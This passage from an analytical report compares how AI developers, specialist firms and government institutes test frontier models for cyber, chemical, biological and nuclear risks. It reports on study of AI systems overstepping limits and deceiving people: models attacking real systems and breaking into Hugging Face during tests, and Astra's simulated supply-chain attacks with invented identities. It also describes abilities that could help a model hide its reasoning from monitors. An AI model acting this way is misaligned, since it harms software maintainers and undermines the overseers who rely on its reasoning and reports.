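Comparisons with earlier reports are even less reliable. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Sol solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges (10%), compared with 15% in the later comparison with Astra. Irregular had added challenges in the meantime, and real targets can become easier once their flaws are public or harder once their makers fix them. Irregular therefore advises comparing models only on the same snapshot of the suite and at the same time. Astra's score of 86 and Sol's score of 34 came from the same snapshot, so comparing them is a much better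 measure of Astra's improvement than comparing 86 with the earlier 19.

### OpenAI's own cyber tests

OpenAI used four public benchmarks, two internal ones and a set of long tests that its own experts supervised. Two of the public benchmarks were already too easy, or nearly too easy, for Astra.

ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a description of each flaw and the code that fixed it, and has to turn the flaw into a working exploit. OpenAI counts how many of 16 milestones the model reaches for each flaw across five attempts. Taking full control in any attempt earns full credit. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested.

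OpenAI suspects that contamination, meaning exposure to the relevant flaws during training, inflated this score. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it had been shown, but it recalled a different published flaw in the same software and succeeded with that. Its success depended on memory rather than the skill the task was meant to test.

SRE-Bench covers reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its source code. Given four attempts at each of 262 challenges, Astra solved 99.2% and Sol 68.7%. The challenges come from 19 privately written programs, so memorisation is less likely to explain the scores. But Astra nearly completed the benchmark on its first appearance, so the benchmark will be little use for measuring a stronger successor.

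The other two public benchmarks needed changes to their scoring or test environment. OpenAI added a second check to SEC-bench Pro, a set of 183 flaws in browser software, after finding that the public grader didn't reliably detect whether a model had identified the intended flaw. ExploitGym has 869 challenges and already uses an AI judge to reject solutions that exploit an unrelated flaw. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while running ExploitGym, and the version used for Astra keeps the test environment offline throughout.

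To deal with contamination, OpenAI built a newer version of ExploitBench from 20 serious V8 flaws published between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff, so Astra couldn't have learned about them in training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra took control far more often than Sol and used far fewer tokens. Astra also found two zero-days during the test and used them in its attacks. These results are better evidence of ability than the perfect score on the original version.

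The other internal test, Sandbox Bench, has 22 challenges on software similar to what OpenAI uses to contain and connect its systems. Astra solved 10 and Sol solved one. All but one of the flaws were zero-days, so published solutions can't explain much of the difference.

OpenAI's experts also tested Astra on widely used, hardened software. The model had each target's source code, standard research tools and web access, and could divide the work among up to 64 subagents, additional AI agents that it directs. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. The runs therefore tested what Astra can do alone, whereas much AI-assisted security research depends on a person to choose promising leads and abandon dead ends.

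Astra built a working attack on a browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official stable release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, the model needed less than 12 hours to go from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers.

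### Why the results on hardened targets differ

Failed tests give only a lower bound on ability, so the two sets of results are compatible. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* also stresses that the results come from separate evaluations. Several differences in conditions probably favoured success in OpenAI's tests.

| | Irregular's FrontierCyber | OpenAI's expert-supervised runs |
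|---|---|---|
| Targets | 226 challenges on real phones, databases, browsers and other systems | Hardened software, including a browser and an operating system |
| Source code | Access varied | Provided |
| Public internet | No access | Web access |
| Number of agents | Not published | Up to 64 subagents |
| Time | Fixed time or token budget, size not published | 41 hours for the browser, under 12 for the operating system |
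| Success on hardened targets | None on "fully hardened" targets | Working attacks on both |

Time and computing budget are the most likely explanation. A team of agents can follow many leads at once, and OpenAI let the browser run continue into a second day. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra also broke into a hardened simulated network in every run that UK AISI completed, taking a median of 42.6 hours. If Irregular stopped its tests much sooner, it could have missed attacks that Astra could complete.

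Access to information could also affect a model's score. In Irregular's earlier tests, Sol noticed that developers had fixed a flaw in a program's source code 55 minutes before its test began. It worked out how to attack the unpatched version and finished five hours after the fix appeared. A model that can read recent changes to its target has a considerable advantage. Irregular kept Astra off the public internet, which may have lowered its score. The precaution was sensible, because *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that models from three developers had compromised real systems during Irregular's tests.

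Judging by the published descriptions, OpenAI's browser target was better protected than the one in the attack that Irregular describes in most detail, so it would be wrong to conclude that OpenAI simply chose easier targets. Irregular's testers had switched off the sandbox, a barrier that keeps hostile code away from the rest of the computer, and Irregular notes that a complete attack would also have required a way out of it. In OpenAI's test, Astra found a way out of the sandbox, though the two browsers may have been different products.

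The two organisations may also mean different things by "hardened". Irregular hasn't published a list of the targets it considers fully hardened or said whether they are the seven Elite challenges. Its published results leave out the budget for each challenge, the number of attempts and the version of Astra it tested. Irregular tested Sol without the cyber safeguards used in the released product. If Astra's safeguards were active, refusals could account for some of Astra's failures.

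OpenAI's account has gaps as well. OpenAI withholds the product names and detailed configurations because some systems may still be vulnerable, which is reasonable but prevents outsiders from checking how hardened those systems were. It also omits the cost of the successful runs and the number of failed ones. Its documents are slightly inconsistent too. *Path to Astra* describes several flaws combined in the operating-system attack, while the system card, published two days later, mentions one. An outside team could resolve more of these questions by repeating the tests with the same tools and budget, then trying that set-up on Irregular's unsolved challenges.

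### The developer as the deeper tester

Both of OpenAI's conditions for the Critical level in cyber refer to hardened targets. With Irregular's tests alone, OpenAI would therefore have had no direct evidence that Astra met either condition, and might have rated the model High, as it had rated Sol. OpenAI's August warning drew on expert assessments as well as internal evaluations. *Path to Astra*, which confirmed the Critical rating, cites ExploitBench, the newer internal version and the expert-supervised runs, but doesn't mention Irregular.

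An outside specialist therefore doesn't always test a model more thoroughly than its developer does. OpenAI employs its own security experts and had the budget to run dozens of agents for more than a day. If Irregular had a smaller budget or a more restricted set-up, its independence and expertise don't make up for that. A developer that relied on a specialist's negative result without checking the budget behind it could seriously underestimate its own model's abilities.

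Irregular mainly added breadth to the cyber testing. OpenAI's in-house tests of Astra focused on finding flaws, exploiting them and reverse engineering. Irregular tested multi-stage intrusion into an organisation, deception of its staff and evasion of its security tools, none of which OpenAI's tests covered. The evasion testing revealed a weakness that OpenAI's tests would have missed. Astra could find and exploit every flaw in the Atomic suite, but it got past the security and monitoring tools only about half the time.

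## Who tests chemical, radiological and nuclear risks?

Developers test models for help with chemical weapons far less than for help with biological ones, and they publish almost nothing about radiological and nuclear weapons. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, it had no outside chemistry evaluator comparable to SecureBio or Irregular, and it used biology tests to judge chemical risk as well. Anthropic consulted three chemistry experts about its Claude Mythos 5.1 and did no dedicated chemical red teaming on Claude Opus 5. Amazon assigned testing for each hazard to an outside team when it evaluated its first Nova models, but it mostly reported what those teams did rather than what they found.

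### Biology as a stand-in for chemistry

OpenAI gives biological and chemical weapons a single rating under its Preparedness Framework. For Astra, it lists ten evaluations in that category, all about biology, and is retiring two of them. OpenAI says it prioritises the biological tests and uses them as indicators for the whole category because biological threats could be more severe than chemical ones.

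The argument about severity is reasonable. Some pathogens spread from person to person, so a small release could grow into a pandemic. A chemical agent doesn't reproduce, so the harm is limited by how much an attacker can make and deliver. Anthropic drew a similar distinction when it tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It asked experts to work on biological scenarios far worse than COVID-19, but chemical scenarios worse than the deadliest known terrorist attacks, which it put at more than 3,000 casualties. A developer that could afford only one set of tests would have good reason to choose biology.

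However, severity is a reason to test biology first, not evidence that a biology score predicts ability in chemistry. It would predict that only if the two kinds of weapon required similar skills and presented similar obstacles. Someone trying to make a virus may need to get DNA past a supplier's screening and then grow the virus in living cells. Someone trying to make a chemical weapon needs to buy the ingredients without attracting attention, carry out the reactions safely and produce a large enough quantity. Both need to troubleshoot failed laboratory work, so some ability probably carries over. But scientists from virology, genetics, microbiology and protein engineering wrote the questions in OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench about problems from their own fields.

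This matters more at the Critical threshold than at High. Because biology and chemistry share a rating, Astra's biology results already make it High for both, which is cautious if the model is weak at chemistry. At Critical, the same method could miss a danger. OpenAI ruled out Critical because Astra fell short on four tests of biological design, in which it had to predict whether altered shells of a gene-therapy virus would work, how mutations would change a human protein, how well bat coronaviruses would enter cells, and how a virus that infects bacteria would evolve. A model could fail all four and still be good at choosing or designing toxic molecules, and none of the listed evaluations would reveal it.

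### Anthropic's chemistry testing in 2026

Anthropic has directly tested some of its models for chemical risks, but not all. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports that the company did no dedicated red teaming for chemical weapons. The company monitored for chemical risks and used classifiers (automatic filters) to block the most serious chemical weapons content that has no legitimate use.

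Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was no more capable than Mythos 5, a model it had tested in June, so it skipped every evaluation that needed human participants. That left five automated tests for biology. Chemistry had no automated tests of weapons risk to fall back on, so it got no testing at all. (The card does include an organic chemistry benchmark, but Anthropic lists it among the model's useful life-science abilities.)

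Anthropic's evidence that Opus 5 was weaker than Mythos 5 also came largely from biology. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated tests, and slightly better on some, so the company relied on other experiments. In the one it describes in most detail, each model had 24 hours and a $10,000 budget to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 produced all 30. An early version of Opus 5 failed in both attempts, one of which ended with 17 unranked designs. This is useful evidence about the models' ability to carry out long research projects, but only indirect evidence about chemical weapons.

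The table compares the two fields in five of Anthropic's 2026 system cards.

| Model | Chemistry | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | No in-house tests; relied on partners | Expert red teaming, two uplift trials, six automated tests |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Red teaming by two experts | Red teaming by over a dozen experts, two uplift trials, four automated tests |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June) | Expert red teaming and an uplift trial with ten chemists | Expert red teaming, an uplift trial with five teams, a research exercise with six biologists, five automated tests |
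| Claude Opus 5 (July) | No dedicated red teaming or automated tests | Five automated tests |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | Red teaming by three experts | Expert red teaming, a research exercise with five biologists, five automated tests |

Mythos 5 had the most thorough chemical testing of the five. Anthropic gave seven chemists with PhDs access to the model, while three others had only the internet. Each worked alone on a task about novel chemical agents, and outside experts graded the results. Anthropic reports significant uplift over the internet-only group and moderate uplift overall. The plans looked plausible on paper but depended on untested physics, and the model couldn't solve the problems of producing an agent at scale.

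A trial with ten people can detect only a large effect. If the model made no difference, the three internet-only chemists would take the bottom three places by chance about once in 120 trials, because there are 120 ways to choose three people from ten. That result would therefore be fairly strong evidence that the model helped. Anthropic's account of the chemical results includes no individual scores, so readers can't tell whether the groups' scores overlapped.

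Anthropic consulted three chemistry experts about Mythos 5.1. Two found its help comparable to a knowledgeable expert's and equal to that of Mythos 5. The third found it a very weak assistant and scored it 0, meaning it offered nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search. Anthropic's list of human-run evaluations for this model doesn't include a repeat of the June trial.

With so few experts, the disagreement is hard to interpret. The third expert may have chosen a harder scenario, worked in a different branch of chemistry or been less skilled at prompting. Prompting could matter a lot, because Anthropic had found that Mythos 5 helped people more when they had more expertise and put more effort into elicitation. A panel of a dozen chemists would show whether a score of 0 was an outlier or common.

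A panel can also have too few chemical weapons experts to trigger a warning on their own. In April Anthropic described a signal that a model might be able to help with novel weapons. It required at least a third of all the experts, and no fewer than three, to give the model the top score of 4. Only two of the experts were there for their knowledge of chemical weapons, so they couldn't have triggered the signal unless several biologists agreed. A model with a dangerous ability only in chemistry could therefore have failed to trigger it, although Anthropic also considers other evidence.

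### How well did biology predict the chemists' findings?

These panels also offer a rough check on OpenAI's method, because Anthropic had experts in both fields assess the same models. In April, the two chemistry experts' findings broadly matched the biologists'. In the June results, however, Anthropic reports that the chemistry experts rated Mythos 5's help at or near the level of a specialist, above the biologists' median rating. A developer that had looked only at the biology ratings would have underestimated the model's help with chemistry.

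The September ratings are harder to compare. The biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2 out of 4. A 3 on Anthropic's scale means help comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, so the chemists' scores were presumably 3, 3 and 0. Their median would be 3, a point above the biologists', but their mean would be 2.

Differences in the tasks could explain some of the gap. If Anthropic kept its April definitions, the chemists were planning attacks with thousands of casualties and the biologists were planning something worse than COVID-19. A model may be more useful for the smaller attack because the task is easier. The ratings still give a reason to doubt that a biology score sets an upper limit on chemical risk, though they don't prove that Claude is more capable in chemistry than in biology.

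The experts' comments suggest that biology tests can only partly stand in for chemistry tests. Experts in both fields found that Mythos 5 gave different estimates when asked the same question again, forgot constraints during long sessions and rarely came up with new ideas. A good biology test could detect these general weaknesses. The chemists also found that the model couldn't reliably write or check SMILES strings, a standard way of representing a molecule's structure as text. They thought it was good at choosing among candidate molecules when several properties had to be balanced, following synthesis procedures and correcting known points of failure. A virology question set would miss most of these strengths and weaknesses in chemistry.

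Deciding what the safeguards should block also requires chemists. After testing Mythos 5, Anthropic added classifiers that restrict advanced biology research in Claude Fable 5, the version it released to the public. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the latest Fable blocks most biology research and high-risk cyber tasks. The chemical filters Anthropic described in April and July covered only high-priority weapons content with no legitimate use. The greater severity of biological attacks could justify the narrower chemical filters. But many chemicals and procedures have both industrial and harmful uses, and two or three experts are a small group to decide how much of that dual-use content to allow.

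The November tests of Mythos 5.2 may have gone a little further beyond biology. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic ran two research exercises, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare-earth elements. Fourteen of the 16 participants in the rare-earth exercise thought they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 13 of 16 in the bacteriophage exercise. Work on rare earths usually involves chemistry, so the rare-earth exercise could become a harmless substitute for testing weapons-related skills in chemistry, as Anthropic's plant-disease exercise is for those in biology. The outside testers named by Help Net Security are UK AISI, METR and Frontier Design, which ran the plant-disease exercise for Mythos 5.1. None of them specialises in chemistry, though UK AISI's work includes chemical misuse.

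### Amazon's contractor for each hazard

Amazon (2025) took a different approach with its first Nova models, assigning a team to each hazard rather than using one hazard as a proxy for another. It hired Deloitte to test biological risks, the Gomes Group at Carnegie Mellon University to test chemical risks, and Nemesys Insights to test radiological and nuclear risks. Its own staff tested cyber attack risks.

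Deloitte's team was formerly Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that helped OpenAI write its tacit-knowledge test. The team asked the Nova models 30 questions about the science behind biological weapons. Its experts graded the answers for accuracy and for usefulness to someone planning harm, then asked further questions when an answer looked worrying. The set was small compared with the 322 questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, but the experts could investigate partial answers that a fixed test would only have scored.

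The Gomes Group, which uses AI in chemical research, combined automated tests with two manual scenarios that involved buying chemicals and mixing them remotely. The scenarios tested for aggregation attacks, in which someone typically splits a dangerous goal into requests that each look harmless. Testing for these attacks suits chemistry well because many ingredients have ordinary uses and the danger may be visible only in the combination. OpenAI's biology question sets contain no equivalent test.

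For the automated tests, the group used one list of 39 hazardous chemicals, including tightly controlled drugs and chemical warfare agents, and another of 362 common chemicals. It ran three main tests on the hazardous list, but Amazon doesn't explain what they measured. In the largest test, which had 1,810 prompts, the group asked the models for each common chemical's NFPA diamond, a label that warns emergency workers about health, flammability, instability and special hazards.

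This test was less thorough than its 1,810 prompts suggest. That number is exactly five times 362, so the group probably used five prompts for each chemical. These may have been one question about the whole label and one about each of its four parts, which would fit Amazon's description of single-turn and multi-turn versions. The answers are public safety information, and correct answers help people handle chemicals safely. The test gives little information about whether the model could help someone make a weapon, which the two manual scenarios addressed much more directly.

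Nemesys Insights began with human red teaming, then tested the models' answers and ran uplift studies. Eight experts in two teams spent six hours developing and refining plans for two scenarios. In one, a violent group obtains and uses cobalt-60, a radioactive material with medical and industrial uses. In the other, a group obtains highly enriched uranium, which can fuel a nuclear weapon, and moves it across borders. Two teams are too few to measure uplift precisely, because any difference between them could come from the people rather than the model.

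Amazon published almost no results from this work. For the hazard-label test, it reports that accuracy was consistent between the single-turn and multi-turn versions, but doesn't give the accuracy itself. It doesn't give Deloitte's grades, the outcome of the purchasing and mixing scenarios, or how much uplift Nemesys found. It also doesn't say what score on any test would have delayed the release. Amazon does report that it used feedback from the outside teams to improve the models during development, so the tests may have had an effect that readers can't see.

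The arrangement shows that a developer can cover all four hazards without its own team for each one, but not that the coverage was deep. The report cites web pages that Amazon accessed in November 2024, so the testing probably took place before 2025. It covers the first Nova models, and Amazon may divide the work differently now.

### Why nuclear testing depends on governments

A specialist company can build a virology test from its staff's knowledge and published research, but much of the equivalent knowledge about nuclear weapons is classified. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act treats information about weapon design as secret unless the government declassifies it. Testers would need some of that information to write realistic questions and to tell a correct answer from one that only sounds convincing. Reporting the results is also difficult, because telling a developer that an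 answer was right could reveal classified information.

Anthropic runs no nuclear or radiological evaluations of its own, according to its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. It relies on the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA evaluates Claude models under a formal partnership that began in February 2024. It gives Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance, which the company uses to develop targeted safety measures with the agency. Anthropic doesn't publish the results.

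The partnership with NNSA gives Anthropic access to expertise that it couldn't easily hire. But outsiders can't judge the tests, because they have only Anthropic's short description of the partnership. They can't tell whether a reassuring result reflects weak elicitation, which they can at least look for in SecureBio's and Irregular's published reports. Anthropic itself may not receive enough detail to check how hard NNSA tried to draw out the model's capabilities.

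Nuclear risks have also become less visible in Anthropic's system cards. In February the company's capability thresholds covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. By April the corresponding thresholds mentioned only chemical and biological weapons, and the contents list of the July card for Opus 5 has no radiological or nuclear section. This doesn't show that NNSA stopped testing, but someone reading the July card can't tell whether anyone tested Opus 5 for these risks. OpenAI's ratings for Astra cover only cyber, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement.

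Secrecy is a weaker reason for leaving radiological testing to governments than it is for nuclear testing, because an attacker could spread radioactive material from a hospital or factory without knowing how to design a nuclear bomb. In the Nemesys scenarios, the cobalt-60 plan continued through to an attack, while the uranium plan covered obtaining and transporting the material but not building a weapon. Amazon doesn't say that classification was the reason for this difference, but the scenarios suggest that private specialists can test radiological attacks and the smuggling of nuclear material without access to weapon designs. They could probably publish more about those tests too, at least in summary. Anthropic's partnership with NNSA covers radiological and nuclear risks, and the results for both remain private.

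## How do government institutes share out deep testing?

Developers leave nuclear testing to governments largely because the knowledge is secret. Private experts exist in chemistry, biology and cyber attack, so government institutes have to decide whether to employ them as staff or contract work out to them. UK AISI appears to do most of its deep testing with its own staff. US CAISI has agreements with five outside organisations for chemistry and biology. The EU AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models, divided most of its technical work into contracts for different types of risk. Several of the specialists also work for AI developers, and SecureBio works for developers, the US government and the EU.

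### What institutes can do that developers can't

Developers mainly test their own models, whereas an institute can run the same tests on models from competing companies. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes UK AISI's suite of 95 narrow cyber tasks in four tiers of difficulty. On the expert-level tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had 68.6%, compared with 52.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. UK AISI could therefore tell that the latest gains in cyber ability were not limited to one company's models.

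Institutes can also call on other parts of government. UK AISI has worked with the National Cyber Security Centre, the British cyber defence agency, on how defenders can use advanced AI. In the United States, an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce can support CAISI. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* recommends using the taskforce to help test AI tools for biological design.

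The British and American institutes have no power to demand a model before its release. They depend on developers' cooperation, except with open-weight models, which anyone can download. UK AISI has measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyber. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

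The EU has legal powers instead. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice explains that the AI Office can monitor compliance and evaluate general-purpose models to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can then ask a developer to reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability. A developer can decline future British or American tests, but the EU's powers apply for as long as it sells its model in Europe.

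### UK AISI's own teams

UK AISI labels the posts on its website by team or subject. The labels include Chem-Bio, Human Influence and Model Transparency, and AISI puts its main cyber evaluations under "Cyber & Autonomous Systems". Red Team posts cover attacks on safeguards and tests of whether models act against their users' intentions. Posts labelled Control cover the monitoring of AI agents that might sabotage their work. The labels show that the institute has its own researchers in both chemical-biological and cyber testing, though not how it is formally organised or how many people work in each area.

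The institute's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, relied more openly on outside help. In 2023 it announced partnerships with organisations including the security company Trail of Bits and Gryphon Scientific.

The outside work that UK AISI has publicised since then is mostly research, new tests and criticism. It worked with Irregular to study computing budgets for cyber tests. In November 2024 it launched a bounty programme that paid outsiders for new evaluations and for software that helps models act as agents. It also paid about £64,000 for a review of its risk assessment methods, according to Find Tender's *Justification*, a British procurement notice. UK AISI did not hand a whole field to a supplier in any of these arrangements, whereas OpenAI comes close to doing so with SecureBio and Irregular.

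Building tests in-house can mean repeating what a specialist has already done. In October 2026 the Chem-Bio team published a study of whether coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from limited published information. SecureBio's ReproBAIT measures much the same ability. This overlap is useful if the two teams share their results, because each can check the other's findings with different tasks. But few people are qualified to build such tests, and the hours they spend on an overlapping biology test can't go toward one for chemistry.

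UK AISI decides how deeply to test a model mainly by how much it appears to improve on earlier ones. Under the tiered plan it published in 2024, it goes beyond automated tests when the results suggest a relevant improvement over the previous best models, and adds full expert red teaming after a large jump or a worrying result. The plan could miss gradual progress. If five models in a row each improved slightly, none might seem different enough from its predecessor to justify deeper tests, even though the fifth was much more capable than the last model experts examined.

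A fixed threshold would solve this problem, because small improvements would eventually add up to cross it. UK AISI said in the same document that it wanted to attach a set of evaluations to each capability threshold and decide in advance which results would count as crossing it. It described both this and the tiers as goals it was still working towards.

### How UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI tested whether Astra could break into a hardened simulated network and what it would do without permission. Astra broke in on every completed run, but the result of the behaviour test was more surprising.

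Several models had attacked real open-source projects during cyber evaluations, including one in UK AISI's own tests in July 2026, so the institute built a simulation of the same situation. Astra received a cyber challenge that previous attempts had failed to solve, in an environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. It could try to solve the challenge honestly or attack targets outside it. Other language models simulated the results of everything Astra did, so it could not reach a real network or person.

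Astra took malicious action outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs (12%), according to results OpenAI published. It wrote harmful code and offered it to an open-source project, invented identities to deceive developers, and made useful contributions first to win their trust. This is a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that the real target relies on. When UK AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500 (0.4%).

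A clearer instruction therefore prevented most of the attacks, but at a rate of 0.4%, a team running 1,000 similar tests would still expect about four. The model's reasoning also suggests that it hadn't overlooked the limits. In a subset of runs more likely to produce this behaviour, Astra considered the scope of the task every time. It often tried to ask the user for permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%), and in some cases its reasoning identified them as automated.

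The main doubt is whether Astra would behave this way if it believed the targets were real. It frequently considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it correctly worked out that nobody could be hurt, the result would be much weaker evidence of danger. However, in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly concluded that parts of a real environment were simulated and then acted outside their limits. UK AISI was running further experiments to tell these explanations apart.

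The result also complicates OpenAI's account of Astra. OpenAI reran 54,218 coding tasks from its staff and found 34 serious cases of misaligned behaviour with Astra, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it describes Astra as better at staying within its authorised scope. UK AISI reported later in September that Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than previous OpenAI models. The findings can both be true because ordinary coding tasks rarely give a model a reason to attack anyone, whereas UK AISI chose a situation that would give a persistent model such a reason. A developer with only the coding results could easily have concluded that Astra was safer in every setting.

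The institute also measured abilities that could help a model evade monitoring. Without writing out its reasoning, Astra succeeded about half the time on competition mathematics problems rated at 30.9 minutes of human work. Sol reached that rate only on problems rated at 3.6 minutes. UK AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the result. Astra also followed instructions about how to word its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol.

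These abilities would make it easier for Astra to hide a plan from anyone reading its reasoning, but UK AISI did not test whether Astra actually evades monitors. It did not have time to complete the tests in which Astra would have worked as an agent. It also relied on OpenAI for information about Astra's reasoning. UK AISI had intended to use summaries of that reasoning to monitor its cyber evaluations, but up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated cyber runs. Although the institute had its own experts, OpenAI's schedule and technical choices still limited its testing.

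### US CAISI's agreements and contractors

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gets early access through agreements with developers, as its British counterpart does. MeriTalk reports that CAISI announced the first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the new agreements cover testing before release and other research. Developers may also provide models with reduced or no safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

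In late 2024, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, and the British institute jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in areas that included biology and cyber. In July 2026 they jointly assessed the cyber ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found it behind the leading closed American models.

NIST also hired specialists for chemistry and biology. Its *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025) names five: the research organisation Battelle, Deloitte, Frontier Design Group, SecureBio and the scientific consultancy Signature Science. GovContractFinder's copy of the notice gives a total ceiling of $3 million and a first period from August 2025 to August 2026, with options for four more years.

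Under these basic ordering agreements, the ceiling limits what an agency can spend but doesn't commit it to spending that much. The agreements settle the terms in advance so that the agency can order particular pieces of work later. Federal Compass' *Commerce Award* lists a single order for SecureBio, dated 17 October 2025 and worth $331,800, or about 11% of its $3 million ceiling. Calling the agreement a $3 million contract would therefore greatly overstate how much testing the government had bought from SecureBio.

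NIST chose suppliers with overlapping skills instead of assigning each a separate hazard. Signature Science (2025) offers red teaming in both chemistry and biology, as well as laboratory studies of whether a novice can use a model to work at an expert's level. CAISI could ask two suppliers to test for the same hazard to see how much the result depends on the tester. It could also order several biology tests and none in chemistry, since an agreement that names both fields doesn't guarantee work in either.

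CAISI still needs its own experts to decide which tests to order and to judge the results. NIST has advertised for staff to evaluate biological AI models, such as tools for designing proteins, under a special hiring authority for jobs with a severe shortage of candidates. CSIS warned that proposed budget cuts threatened the expertise of both NIST and CAISI. If an institute loses those people, more contractors won't fully replace them, because nobody on staff will be able to tell a thorough test from a superficial one.

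### The EU AI Office's contracts by risk

The EU went furthest in dividing the work by domain. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender split into six lots that organisations could win separately. Five lots each covered one type of risk: CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons, cyber offence, loss of control over AI, harmful manipulation, and broader risks to society. The six lots averaged about €1.5 million each.

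FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, leads the group that won the CBRN lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) names its partners as SecureBio and SaferAI, which works on governance and risk modelling. The subcontractors are GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for CBRN threats and Equistamp for building evaluations. FAR.AI will also do red teaming as a subcontractor on the manipulation lot. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, says in *AI safety project work* (2026) that it is involved in the lot for wider social risks.

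Over three years, the CBRN group will hold workshops with the AI Office to describe how an attack might happen and set risk thresholds. It will also develop tests, try to break models' safeguards and brief the Commission on new developments. SecureBio (2026) says it will bring existing tests, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, into the Commission's framework and write new ones for dangers that current tests miss. SecureBio will also check quality, measure how human experts perform, and build the software to run biology tests consistently.

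Dividing the tender this way makes someone responsible for each of the five risks. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can show this for chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. But responsibility is less clear within the CBRN lot. FAR.AI lists SecureBio for biology and Nemesys for all four hazards, and no member that specialises in chemistry. Biology has the most finished tests, so it could dominate here too unless the contract reserves time for each hazard.

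### Which arrangement suits which problem?

The British approach works best when a danger doesn't fit one field. UK AISI's supply-chain test of Astra needed people who understood hacking and people who study why models disobey their users, and the institute could bring them together from its own teams as soon as the incidents showed a need. Under the EU's division, that test might belong to either the cyber contractor or the loss-of-control contractor, and the AI Office would have to notice the overlap and decide which should run it. But in-house teams are expensive to maintain, and an institute can examine deeply only the fields it has hired for.

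Contracts by domain make officials less likely to overlook a known risk. They are less suited to unexpected risks, because a three-year contract reflects what officials worried about when they wrote the tender. The American agreements are more flexible because CAISI can order a test when it needs one, but only if it has the money and someone identifies what to test.

These differences matter less if all three governments end up consulting the same people. Most of the known specialists also work for companies whose models the governments want to assess. (Frontier Design Group appears to be the Frontier Design that worked with Anthropic.)

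| Specialist | Government work | Work for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Agreement with NIST for CAISI; partner in the EU's CBRN contract | Pre-release tests for OpenAI; licences its tests to several developers |
| Deloitte | Agreement with NIST for CAISI | Biology tests for Amazon |
| Frontier Design | Agreement with NIST for CAISI | Research exercise for Anthropic |
| Signature Science | Agreement with NIST for CAISI | Offers red teaming with developers |
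| Nemesys Insights | Subcontractor in the EU's CBRN contract | Radiological and nuclear tests for Amazon |
| Irregular | Joint research with UK AISI | Cyber tests for OpenAI |

Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, report that besides testing models for developers, SecureBio gave them training datasets and lists of dangerous biological topics to filter out of training data, and that the developers used these in designing several frontier models. If SecureBio later tested one of those models for a government, it would partly be judging its own work, and it would have a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

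Nothing published suggests that SecureBio has softened a result, and its warning about the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra is evidence that it hasn't. Government contracts may make it more independent, because losing one developer's business would hurt it less. A ban on working for both governments and developers would also make experienced evaluators harder to find. Few biologists are qualified in this field, and those who have tested models before release know things about them that a newcomer would take months to learn.

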